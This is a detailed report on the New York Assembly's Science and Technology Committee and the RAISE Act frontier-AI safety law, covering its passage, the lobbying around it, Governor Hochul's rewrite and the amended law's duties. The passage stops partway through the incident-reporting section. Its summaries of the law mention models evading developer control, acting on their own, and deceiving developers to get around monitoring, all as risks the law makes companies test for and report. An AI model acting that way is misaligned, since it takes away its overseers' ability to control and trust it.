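# The New York State Assembly Science and Technology Committee and the RAISE Act

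## The committee, its powers and its AI bills

The Science and Technology Committee is one of 39 standing committees of the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature. In March 2025 it received the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat and former engineer. The bill concerns the safety of frontier models, meaning very large AI models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The Act has two versions. Both chambers passed the June 2025 text on June 12 of that year. The amended law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaces it and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

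How much a small committee can do to such a bill depends on the route that bills take through Albany.

### How a bill moves through the Assembly

A member files a bill with a memorandum on its purpose, cost and penalties. The Speaker, who leads the Assembly, then refers the bill to a standing committee. Under the *Rules of the Assembly of the State of New York 2025-2026* (2026), the committee can approve the bill, reject it or hold it for further study, and its members must normally have the final printed version for seven days before they vote. A sponsor can file a request to force a vote on a stalled bill, but each member can file only four a session, by the second Tuesday in April.

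The sponsor can also amend the bill during this process. Each amended version has a new letter at the end of the bill's number, and the number of amendments is unlimited, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. Bores's bill began as A6453, and its second amended version, A6453-B, is the June 2025 text.

A bill approved by one committee often goes to another. A bill that creates or changes a fine or other penalty goes to the Codes Committee, which may review only the penalties and the procedure for imposing them. A bill that spends state money goes to Ways and Means. In roughly the last three weeks of the session, every bill that would otherwise go straight to the floor goes first to Rules. The Speaker chairs Rules and so strongly influences which bills reach a vote before adjournment. The header of the June 2025 text, in the New York State Senate's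 *Responsible AI safety and education act*, shows that the bill was rewritten in Science and Technology, referred to Codes and rewritten again there.

On the floor, a bill needs three readings on three different days, unless the governor sends a "message of necessity" or the house makes an exception. Both chambers have to pass the same text, so sponsors often introduce identical bills in each. If the Senate passes its bill first, the Assembly can substitute it for the identical Assembly bill on its calendar and vote on the Senate bill instead. The Assembly bill's own history then stops, so someone who looks it up by number may find it still listed as "in committee" after the Senate bill has become law.

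The governor's time to decide on a bill begins when it is delivered to her, which can be months after it passes. She has ten days, not counting Sundays, or thirty if the bill arrives when the legislature is out of session. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, the sponsor of a bill that passed the Senate first can ask to delay its delivery, and a decision on a bill passed in June can come as late as New Year's Eve. This leaves months for bargaining, which usually results in a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the bill after legislators agree to pass a second bill changing it.

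An Assembly term lasts two years, and bills not enacted by the end of it lapse. Bills from 2025 carried over into 2026. A bill that the Assembly had passed but that went no further returned to the third-reading calendar and did not have to clear its committee again unless the sponsor or the committee's chair asked for that.

### The committee and its chair

Under the New York State Assembly's rules, the Science and Technology Committee's jurisdiction includes whatever the Speaker refers to it and oversight of the agencies in its field, with no set list of subjects. The Speaker also appoints the chair and members. With nine seats, it is among the smallest committees in the Assembly (Ways and Means has 35). Seats are divided in proportion to the parties' strength in the whole Assembly, with any fraction rounded up for the majority. Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores* lists 103 Democrats and 47 Republicans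 in the Assembly, which works out to seven Democrats and two Republicans on the committee. A bill needs five votes to advance from the committee.

Steven Otis, a Westchester Democrat and former mayor of Rye, has chaired the committee since its first year, 2021. In an interview for City & State's *Working to connect New Yorkers and improve local governance* (2025), he said he had pushed for it to become a full committee and named cybersecurity, data privacy and AI as its main concerns. BillTrack50's *New York Assembly Science and Technology Committee* lists 24 Assembly bills that went to the committee between January and June 2025, 15 of which concern AI, algorithms or deepfakes.

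The committee's own account of this work is hard to come by. Every standing committee owes the Speaker a report on its activities by December 15 each year. The New York State Assembly's *Annual Reports* page has one for 2024 from most of the committees, but none from Science and Technology. (Under the amended law, the committee's leaders will themselves receive an annual report.)

Otis had no opponent on the ballot in November 2026, but the Speaker appoints the committee chair for the Assembly that takes office in January 2027. Bores's term ends on January 1.

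### Hearings

The committee scheduled two joint hearings on AI for December 2025, both with oral testimony by invitation only. The New York State Legislature's *Public Hearing Calendar* (2025) lists a December 16 hearing with the Insurance Committee on AI in insurance underwriting and pricing, and a December 17 hearing with the Labor and Governmental Employees committees on AI in the workforce.

In their notice for the second hearing, the New York State Assembly's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on New York's Workforce* (2025), the three chairs cited a 2024 MIT estimate that AI could directly affect around 20 percent of workplace tasks, but added that much of the research was already out of date. Crichton (2025), in *Assembly hearing addresses how AI is affecting New York's workforce*, reported that Harry Bronson, the Labor chair, set possible productivity gains against studies warning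 of displaced workers. Sam Wheeler, who heads the Writers Guild of America East, a union for 7,500 people in writing and other media work, testified that the union was not trying to stifle AI, but that even fans of the technology should agree that "we need guardrails to protect both journalists and the public."

The committee had considered some of these issues before. Its list of notices from the New York State Assembly includes hearings on AI and the workforce from October 2023, financial technology and banking from February 2024, and consumer protection and safety in AI from September 2024. The list includes no hearing on the RAISE Act, but this is only weak evidence that the committee never held one, because the list also omits the December 17 hearing.

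### Automated decisions by state agencies

Otis told City & State that the committee's most significant bill of 2024 was one on state agencies' use of AI. The description fits the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), which passed the New York State Senate 61 to 0 in 2024. Hochul signed it that December, with chapter amendments.

The bargain mostly produced a duty to disclose. The state's Office of Information Technology Services must keep an inventory of the AI tools that agencies use, chiefly in employment, and post information about them on a public website. Otis argues that people can't object to a tool they have never heard of. That seems right, though outsiders still have to find the tools' faults themselves.

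The second bill in the bargain appears to be S822 of 2025, since BillTrack50's summary describes the same inventory. S822, which is now law, also provides that AI systems shall not affect employees' existing rights under collective bargaining agreements. Its Assembly companion, A433, went to Otis's committee on January 8, 2025 and was still listed as "in committee" that October.

A successor bill, S7599, and its companion, A8295, followed within months. They require government agencies to assess the impact of automated decision-making and to disclose the tools they use. The committee had A8295 for only 17 days. Open States, a site that compiles legislative records, dates the referral to May 12, 2025. New prints followed on May 14 and May 23, and the committee sent the bill to the Rules Committee on May 29. That was six days after the last print instead of the usual seven, which the rules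 allow when a majority of the committee consents and the bill goes to the Rules Committee. The bill was rewritten twice more, on June 4 and June 9, after it had left the committee.

The Senate passed S7599-C on June 12. The Assembly formally referred it to Science and Technology the same day, then substituted it for A8295-D and passed it on June 16. According to Open States, the bill reached the governor on December 8. Hochul signed it on December 19 as Chapter 711, with an approval memo, an optional statement of her reasons for signing.

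### Bores's other AI bills

The RAISE Act was one of several AI bills that Bores sent to the committee in 2025. Of the others, A6578, the Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, made the most progress. It would require generative AI developers to post information about their training data on their websites, including a high-level summary of the datasets. By October 2025, BillTrack50 showed that it had passed the Assembly and crossed to the Senate. If it got no further that year, the carry-over rule put it back on the Assembly's third-reading calendar for 2026.

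A6540 reached the committee on March 5, 2025, the same day as the RAISE Act. A6540 would require providers of systems that generate or alter media to include provenance data, a record of where the content came from. The bill was still in committee that October.

A8833, the Understanding Artificial Intelligence Responsibility Act, would hold developers of certain models strictly liable for certain injuries. An injured person would not have to prove that the developer was careless, and good precautions would be no defense. In that respect, the bill is harsher than a safety-planning law. Bores introduced it on June 9, 2025, about two months after that year's deadline for forcing a committee vote. The New York State Senate's *Understanding artificial intelligence responsibility act* (2025) lists it in the Science and Technology Committee.

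Some of Bores's AI bills seem to have gone to other committees. The New York State Assembly's *Sponsored Legislation* page for Bores includes A768, the New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act, and A8523, which would require provenance data in certain political communications. BillTrack50 lists neither among the bills referred to Science and Technology. A later bill, A10379, would prohibit AI companies from using features considered unsafe for minors.

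### The New York AI Act and the rest of the docket

Bores also co-sponsors the New York AI Act (A8884, with Senate companion S1169), whose main Assembly sponsor is Michaelle Solages. The bill addresses discrimination by AI systems that help decide things like who gets a job or a loan. It would require independent audits of high-risk systems, and the attorney general and private individuals could sue to enforce it. The Assembly bill went to Otis's committee on June 9, 2025 and was still there in October.

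The fullest argument over the bill took place in the Senate, where its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, held a hearing of the Internet and Technology Committee on January 15, 2026. Otis and Solages both attended. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) is a sponsor's account, but it describes the objections at length.

Representatives of two unions spoke first, both in support. Mia McDonald of the Communications Workers of America described broadband technicians whose GPS trackers may flag any deviation from the route, even a stop to use the bathroom. Odetty Tineo of DC 37, which represents 150,000 workers in New York City, cited an audit of a tool that the city's child welfare agency used to pick families for investigation. The tool's training data were more than a decade old, and some of its factors were proxies for race and class. Tineo wanted the LOADinG Act's framework extended to private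 employers.

The industry witnesses objected mainly to the audits. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, a group of 550 technology companies, argued that there are not yet enough qualified auditors or a standard for them to apply, so companies would look for auditors who gave favorable results. Spyropoulos also warned that requiring five days' notice before each decision would cause "notice fatigue." Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance preferred impact assessments that companies conduct themselves. The complaint about auditors is serious, but Pensyl's proposal would leave companies judging their own systems, which is the problem outside audits are meant to solve.

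Senator Michelle Hinchey pointed out that the industry panel had argued both that existing law is adequate and that the country needs a national AI standard. The two claims are consistent if the panel meant that current law suffices and any new rule should be federal. That position is still awkward for witnesses who accepted that algorithmic discrimination is happening now. Gonzalez pressed the point by citing cases that existing law had failed to prevent, including an Amazon résumé-sorting tool that kept women out of first-round interviews.

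When Gonzalez published the report in May 2026, its stated purpose was still to collect responses that might help in adjusting the bill.

Much of the committee's remaining AI docket from 2025 had not moved far by that October, going by BillTrack50's record:

| Bill | What it would do | Status, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A1332 | Create a state office to set standards for safe, fair algorithms | In committee |
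| A3265 | Enact an "AI bill of rights" for people subject to automated decisions | In committee |
| A3356 | License high-risk advanced AI systems and prohibit some others | In committee |
| A3361 | Create a temporary commission to study the regulation of AI, robotics and automation | Passed the Assembly |
| A3411 (twin S934) | Make generative AI systems display a notice that their outputs may be inaccurate | Senate twin passed the Senate |
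| A7278 | Stop state agencies from using AI to decide on people's rights, benefits or services, with exceptions | In committee |
| A8595 | Make AI developers disclose their use of journalism in training, and let publishers sue | In committee |

Assemblymember Clyde Vanel's AI bill of rights was still in the committee in December 2025, according to Smith & Moses' *Enacts the New York artificial intelligence bill of rights*. Any of these bills that fails to pass both chambers by the end of 2026 lapses with the Assembly's term, and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it. Members have been able to file bills for the 2027 session since November 15.

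## Drafting and passage of the RAISE Act, March to June 2025

### The sponsors and the California bill

Before he entered politics, Bores worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. He has said he left in 2019 because of its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. He also has a master's degree in computer science, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*. Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored the bill in the Senate.

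They modeled the bill on SB 1047, the California frontier AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) notes that Bores kept SB 1047's thresholds of more than 10^26 computational operations and over $100 million in computing costs. But he told Pluribus News that he had narrowed and simplified the California bill. For example, his version had no equivalent of its public cloud computing cluster or its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

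In a memo accompanying the bill, Bores wrote that AI labs need to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. He said the bill was just meant to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all." By June, the sponsors had dropped the outside review and the protection for employees.

### From committee to the floor

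A6453 spent 85 days in the Science and Technology Committee. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) dates its arrival to March 5, an amendment to May 16 and the committee's approval to May 29, when the bill went to Codes. Bores amended it again there on June 9. Two days later it moved to Ways and Means, with no sign that Codes had voted on it. On June 12, the last scheduled day of the session, it went through Ways and Means and Rules and reached the floor, where the Assembly substituted the Senate's S6953-B and passed it.

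The Senate moved even faster at the end. S6953 went to the Internet and Technology Committee on March 27, and Gounardes amended it on June 3 and June 9. According to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), the Senate discharged the committee on June 12, taking the bill from it without its approval. The bill then went through the Rules Committee and passed the same day. Otis's committee therefore seems to have been the only technology committee in either chamber to approve the RAISE Act.

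Otis also sponsored the bill, probably joining after June 9. BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025) lists him among 48 Assembly sponsors, three of them Republicans, but he is not among the 41 on the June 9 print.

The RAISE Act passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. *RTFB*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the bill, gives the count by party. In the Senate, 37 Democrats and 21 Republicans voted for the bill and one Democrat voted against it. In the Assembly, all 95 Democrats who voted were in favor, while 24 Republicans voted for it and 22 against.

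### What changed between March and June

The table compares the original Assembly print, the first amended Senate print (S6953-A), and the June 2025 text. "Distilled" models are smaller ones that developers train on a larger model's outputs to get similar capabilities.

| | Original print, March 5 | S6953-A, June 3 | June 2025 text, printed June 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
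| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety plan before training, for companies about to become large developers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5%, then 15%, of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Both |
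| Distilled models | All | All | Only those with a computing cost over $5 million |
| Crimes by the AI itself | "Limited human intervention" | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" |
| Harm by a person using the model | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Same | Counts only if the developer was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |

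Nearly every change in the last column favors developers. The earlier amendment replaced percentage-based penalty caps with fixed amounts, which mostly helped the biggest companies. The caps are the same under both methods for a developer that has spent $200 million on computing, but for one that has spent $1 billion, the cap on a first penalty fell from $50 million to $10 million.

The deleted audit section would have required an independent auditor with access to unredacted material to assess the developer's compliance and internal controls every year, note any violations and sign a report. The developer would have had to publish that report with redactions. MultiState attributes the deletion to concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. The week after the bill passed, a California working group on frontier AI published a final report that recommended audits.

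The deleted whistleblower section protected employees who warned their employer or the attorney general of an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. Bores explained the deletion by saying that New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. That law does protect workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But it probably covers most, not all, of what the section did, because the section also named unpaid advisers and corporate officers and provided for penalties of up to $10,000 that would go to the employee.

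The version that Otis's committee approved, the Assembly's A print of May 16, probably still had both sections. The Senate's A print still had them on June 3, and Bores was still stressing audits and whistleblower protections in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act* (2025), a podcast episode released on May 20. If the committee's version did have them, the sponsors removed them eleven days after the committee's approval, and the committee never voted on the text that passed.

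The cuts came late enough to confuse people. The June 2025 text does not require any outside review, but the Assembly's press release mentioned third-party review, and so did WXXI News (2025), four days after the vote. Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) identified the bill that passed as A6453A, the earlier print.

### What the June 2025 text required

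The June 2025 text published by the New York State Senate applied only to large developers, defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model either took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train, or was distilled from such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Only the final training run counted toward the cost, not failed runs or early experiments.

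A startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have passed the $5 million threshold and made a frontier model of its own, but it would have needed to spend another $94 million to count as a large developer. The bill exempted universities engaged in academic research. It covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which includes any widely used model. In June 2025, Mowshowitz thought only one existing model, xAI's Grok 3, had probably passed 10^26 operations.

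Most of the duties depended on the term "critical harm," which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's frontier model. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion would therefore not be a critical harm if criminals directed the model through it step by step, but it could be if the model carried out the attack on its own.

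Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put a written safety and security protocol into effect. The protocol had to describe:

- protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm
- cybersecurity measures against theft or misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers
- tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, which had to consider whether people could misuse or modify it and whether it could evade its developer's control

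The protocol also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect things like trade secrets and public safety, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. State officials could ask for a version redacted only where federal law required it. The developer had to review the protocol every year, record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

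The strictest rule banned deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June 2025 text did not require the developer to have determined that the risk was unreasonable, although MultiState describes the ban as applying when the developer "determines" this. The attorney general could therefore have sued a company that honestly believed its model was safe. The definition of "deploying" covers both giving outsiders access, which is how Mowshowitz reads it, and a company's own use of a model for anything other than training, developing or evaluating models or complying with the law.

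Developers also had to report each "safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Any known critical harm counted. So did four lesser kinds of event, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, leak or escape of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
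- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model

The report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified and a short, plain description.

Only the attorney general could enforce these requirements, by asking a court for an order or for a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could act before anyone was hurt. Mowshowitz notes that the fines did not grow with the damage, so a disaster that cost billions would have carried the same maximum. Other laws, including those under which victims could sue, still applied.

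### Anthropic's objections

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the most closely watched critic because his company develops frontier models and has often warned of their dangers. Shortly after the vote, he wrote on social media that some key definitions were too broad or unclear. He also worried that the state might take action before developers had a chance to fix a deficient safety plan. He thought the 72-hour deadline and the loose definition of an incident would produce many needless reports that distracted from real problems. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* also quotes his warning of "a real risk to smaller companies", which he based on possible multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations.

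Bores called parts of this misleading. He said that the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing for final training runs, and that courts typically impose maximum fines only for severe violations. He added that financial companies already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that the first report could be short. He also argued that always letting violators fix problems first would make a law enforced only by the attorney general "effectively toothless." Gounardes said in TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* that Anthropic's criticism "misses the mark."

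Bores was right about small companies. The June 2025 text also tied penalties to the severity of the violation, which weakens the point about technicalities. Clark's complaint about definitions is stronger. An AI agent might take unrequested actions many times a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the text did not specify how much added risk, or how much evidence of it, would make one reportable. A cautious company could well report too much. Mowshowitz answers that the burden on the company would be small because a report could be a couple of sentences long. But state employees would still have to sort through the reports.

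Clark generally preferred a single national rule, but Congress was not offering one at the time. Republicans there had proposed to stop states from regulating AI models for ten years. Gounardes and Bores (2025) called this "a 10-year regulatory vacuum" in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*.

### Startups and open models

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a bigger claim, calling the bill an "eviction notice" for New York's 9,000 AI startups. Mowshowitz replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything, which seems right given the $100 million threshold. The law scholar Peter Salib, in *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?*, was more puzzled by writers who accept that AI could cause large-scale disasters and that targeted rules are needed, but who oppose the targeted bills that legislators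 propose. His latest example was Kevin Frazier, who had written against the RAISE Act. Salib is himself skeptical of AI regulation in general.

The Chamber also said that the legislature had rushed the bill and held no public hearing. "Rushed" describes the whole process poorly, since Transformer had first covered the bill in January and the committee had it for twelve weeks, but it better describes the final text, which was three days old when it passed. Mowshowitz dismissed the complaint about hearings, saying that New York bills don't normally get them, but the Senate later held one on the New York AI Act.

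The AI Alliance (2025), which represents developers and researchers of open-source AI, made the most substantial industry case against the bill. In a letter to legislative leaders two days before the vote, it argued that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, cannot foresee or prevent everything that others do with them. It said that developers held responsible for those uses would stop releasing large open models in New York, and that this would hurt startups that depend on the models, even though the bill did not apply to those startups directly.

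The letter overstated the developers' exposure. Harm caused by someone else counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the person's conduct was a foreseeable, probable consequence that better precautions could reasonably have prevented. The bill also gave victims no new right to sue. Still, a company that has released a model's weights can't take them back or stop users from removing its safeguards. The ban on unreasonably risky deployment would therefore have restricted an open model sooner than the same model running on the company's own servers, and whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is.

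The AI Alliance also called the computing threshold a bad proxy for risk, because smaller, more efficient models were already competing with the largest ones. This criticism is fair, and the rule on distilled models only partly dealt with it. But the criticism implies that the bill would miss some dangerous models, which is a weak argument for having no bill.

Some critics predicted that companies would withhold their best models from New York. Bores told TechCrunch that the burden was too light for that. Most of the affected companies already published safety plans of some kind, and Mowshowitz estimated that the main new work would be to include the tests they intended to run.

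### The case for the bill

Companies' existing safety plans were also central to the argument for the bill. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, said that many major companies had promised to write such plans but no law required them to, so a company under competitive pressure could cut corners. He compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags. As evidence of the danger, he cited OpenAI's own finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. Accountable Tech (2025), an advocacy group that backed the bill along with youth activists, argued that other industries already had to meet comparable safety standards.

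This is a good argument for making companies publish their plans and keep to them. It is less convincing as evidence that the plans would be good, since the June 2025 text let developers decide most of their content and no longer included an auditor to check the results. Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the bill, thought it was "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs and was not enough on its own. He still expected publication to help, because outsiders could criticize weak plans and press companies to improve them.

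He also wrote that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill, though he conceded that few of them were thinking about it much. He did not name the pollster or give the question or sample size, so the figure is weak evidence of what voters thought about the June 2025 text.

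## The governor's rewrite, June 2025 to March 2026

### Why the bill waited six months

The legislature passed the June 2025 text on June 12, but it did not reach Governor Hochul until December 9. In practice, the governor chooses when a bill arrives. The legislature passes more bills than her staff can review at once (1,007 in 2022), so by informal agreement she requests them in batches. The easy ones usually come first and the most contentious last, according to *The Bill Passed*, a guide from the government watchdog group Reinvent Albany. The Senate's rules set a 45-day deadline for sending her a bill that passed there first, but sponsors typically use their right to delay delivery.

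Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, heard a less flattering explanation from unnamed sources, who suggested that Hochul let the bill linger to get as much as she could out of both sides. That is speculation, but both sides did raise money for her 2026 reelection campaign. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser on October 3 that brought in nearly $250,000, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor who opposed the bill, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*

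### Who lobbied her

The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, was one of the most active groups. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that by early October the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year and had spent more than $100,000 on digital ads since June. Both figures cover New York AI bills in general. The network spent almost $60,000 of the ad money on Google ads against the RAISE Act, and those ads appeared more than 6 million times.

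*New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include universities as well as technology companies, probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on ads in the month before the signing. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. The disclosed sums are small for an industry this rich and far below what a super PAC had pledged to spend against candidates like Bores, who was by then running for Congress.

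Lobbyists pressed Hochul to drop the ban on deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." WSHU (2025) reported that they called the wording vague and said it could stifle innovation. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable," though many laws share that problem.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published a December 12 letter in which New York parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some of them had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. Their appeal was powerful, but the June 2025 text dealt with large-scale disasters, not harms of this kind.

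### The opening offer

Hochul's first proposal crossed out the entire June 2025 text and replaced it with SB 53, the transparency law that California had enacted in September, almost word for word. Reporters first learned of this from unnamed sources, but Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) was based on the document itself. The proposal would have:

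- applied the main duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, whatever they spent on computing
- removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and the rule on distilled models
- given developers 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours
- capped every fine at $1 million

Samuels argued that if New York adopted California's framework, the two states would in effect create a national standard. The sponsors' side countered, with good reason, that SB 53 already bound the same companies, so a copy would add little except a second attorney general who could punish them. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the proposal and vetoing the bill. Her sources also said the proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group preferred some of the wording in the June 2025 text.

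Hochul had until December 20 to act on the bill. (Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) puts both the bill's delivery to her and the deadline a day earlier.) Legislative leaders would not accept an unmodified copy of SB 53, and Route Fifty's sources thought a veto was likely if Hochul would not compromise.

### What the sponsors won back

Hochul did compromise, and on December 19 she signed the June 2025 text on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the deal as SB 53 with a handful of additions. The sponsors regained the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, rather than how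 it "approaches" them, as Hochul had proposed. That change makes it harder to comply with just a statement of principles. The sponsors also secured fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and a new state office with the power to write rules.

The bill's sponsors lost the computing-cost threshold and the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. Gounardes later told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's staff would not give up the California model: "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

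Hochul wrote in her approval memo that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This is a fair criticism of how the June 2025 text defined a safety incident, and Anthropic had made a similar one. But the rewrite could have made the definition more specific without narrowing it so much.

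The arrangement confused even specialists. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) combines the old text's $100 million threshold for computing costs with the new fines and lists a yearly outside audit that neither version contains.

### Eight days in March

Bores introduced the replacement, A9449, on January 6, 2026, and the Assembly referred it to the Science and Technology Committee. Gounardes's identical bill, S8828, became law instead. PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*, a legislative tracking page, shows that S8828 passed the Senate 58 to 1 on January 28, the same margin as in June. It then went to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee, replaced A9449 on February 25 and passed the Assembly on March 11.

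That left eight days before the June 2025 text was to take effect, on the 90th day after signing. A labor federation's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) gives the date as March 19. Gounardes's spokesperson had said in January that lawmakers would not be doing their jobs properly if they missed that deadline. But the replacement did not reach Hochul until March 20, and she signed it on March 27 as Chapter 96 of 2026.

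The section of S8828 that moved the start date to January 1, 2027 took effect when the bill was signed. The June 2025 text's own start date had already passed, so that text seems to have been nominally in force for eight days, from March 19 through March 26. A large developer that deployed a model in those eight days without a safety and security protocol would have been breaking the law, but an attorney general would have had little reason to sue because both chambers had already passed a replacement.

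### Who the amended law covers

The amended law (New York State Assembly, 2026) has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers.

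A company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which had no revenue but probably enough computing to fall under the June 2025 text. Under the amended law, such a company has only the basic duties, and only if it passes 10^26 operations. The amended law also drops the separate rule for distilled models.

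The amended law keeps the exemption for academic research, but only for accredited colleges and universities in New York. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. Like the June 2025 text, the amended law covers only models with a link to New York.

### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

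- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Losses in share value don't count as damage, and neither lawful federal government activity nor information already available elsewhere counts as a source of catastrophic risk.

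The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

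A company violates the amended law if it breaks its own framework, but it chooses what the framework contains. The law does not forbid releasing a model that fails the company's tests unless the framework does. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a violation by promising less. The requirement for detail limits this only somewhat, because a detailed framework can still be lenient.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers little more than basic product details, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many AI companies already publish with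 a new model, is enough if it contains the same information.

Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, through a separate, confidential channel. The summaries are due every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. This matters because a company may use a model for months before releasing it to the public.

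### Incident reports and stolen weights

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or removal of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
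- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a model that the developer's own tests have shown can help with biological weapons, but no one is hurt. The June 2025 text published by the New York State Senate gave developers 72 hours to tell the state about a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This theft probably would have qualified, since thieves can strip out a model's safeguards.

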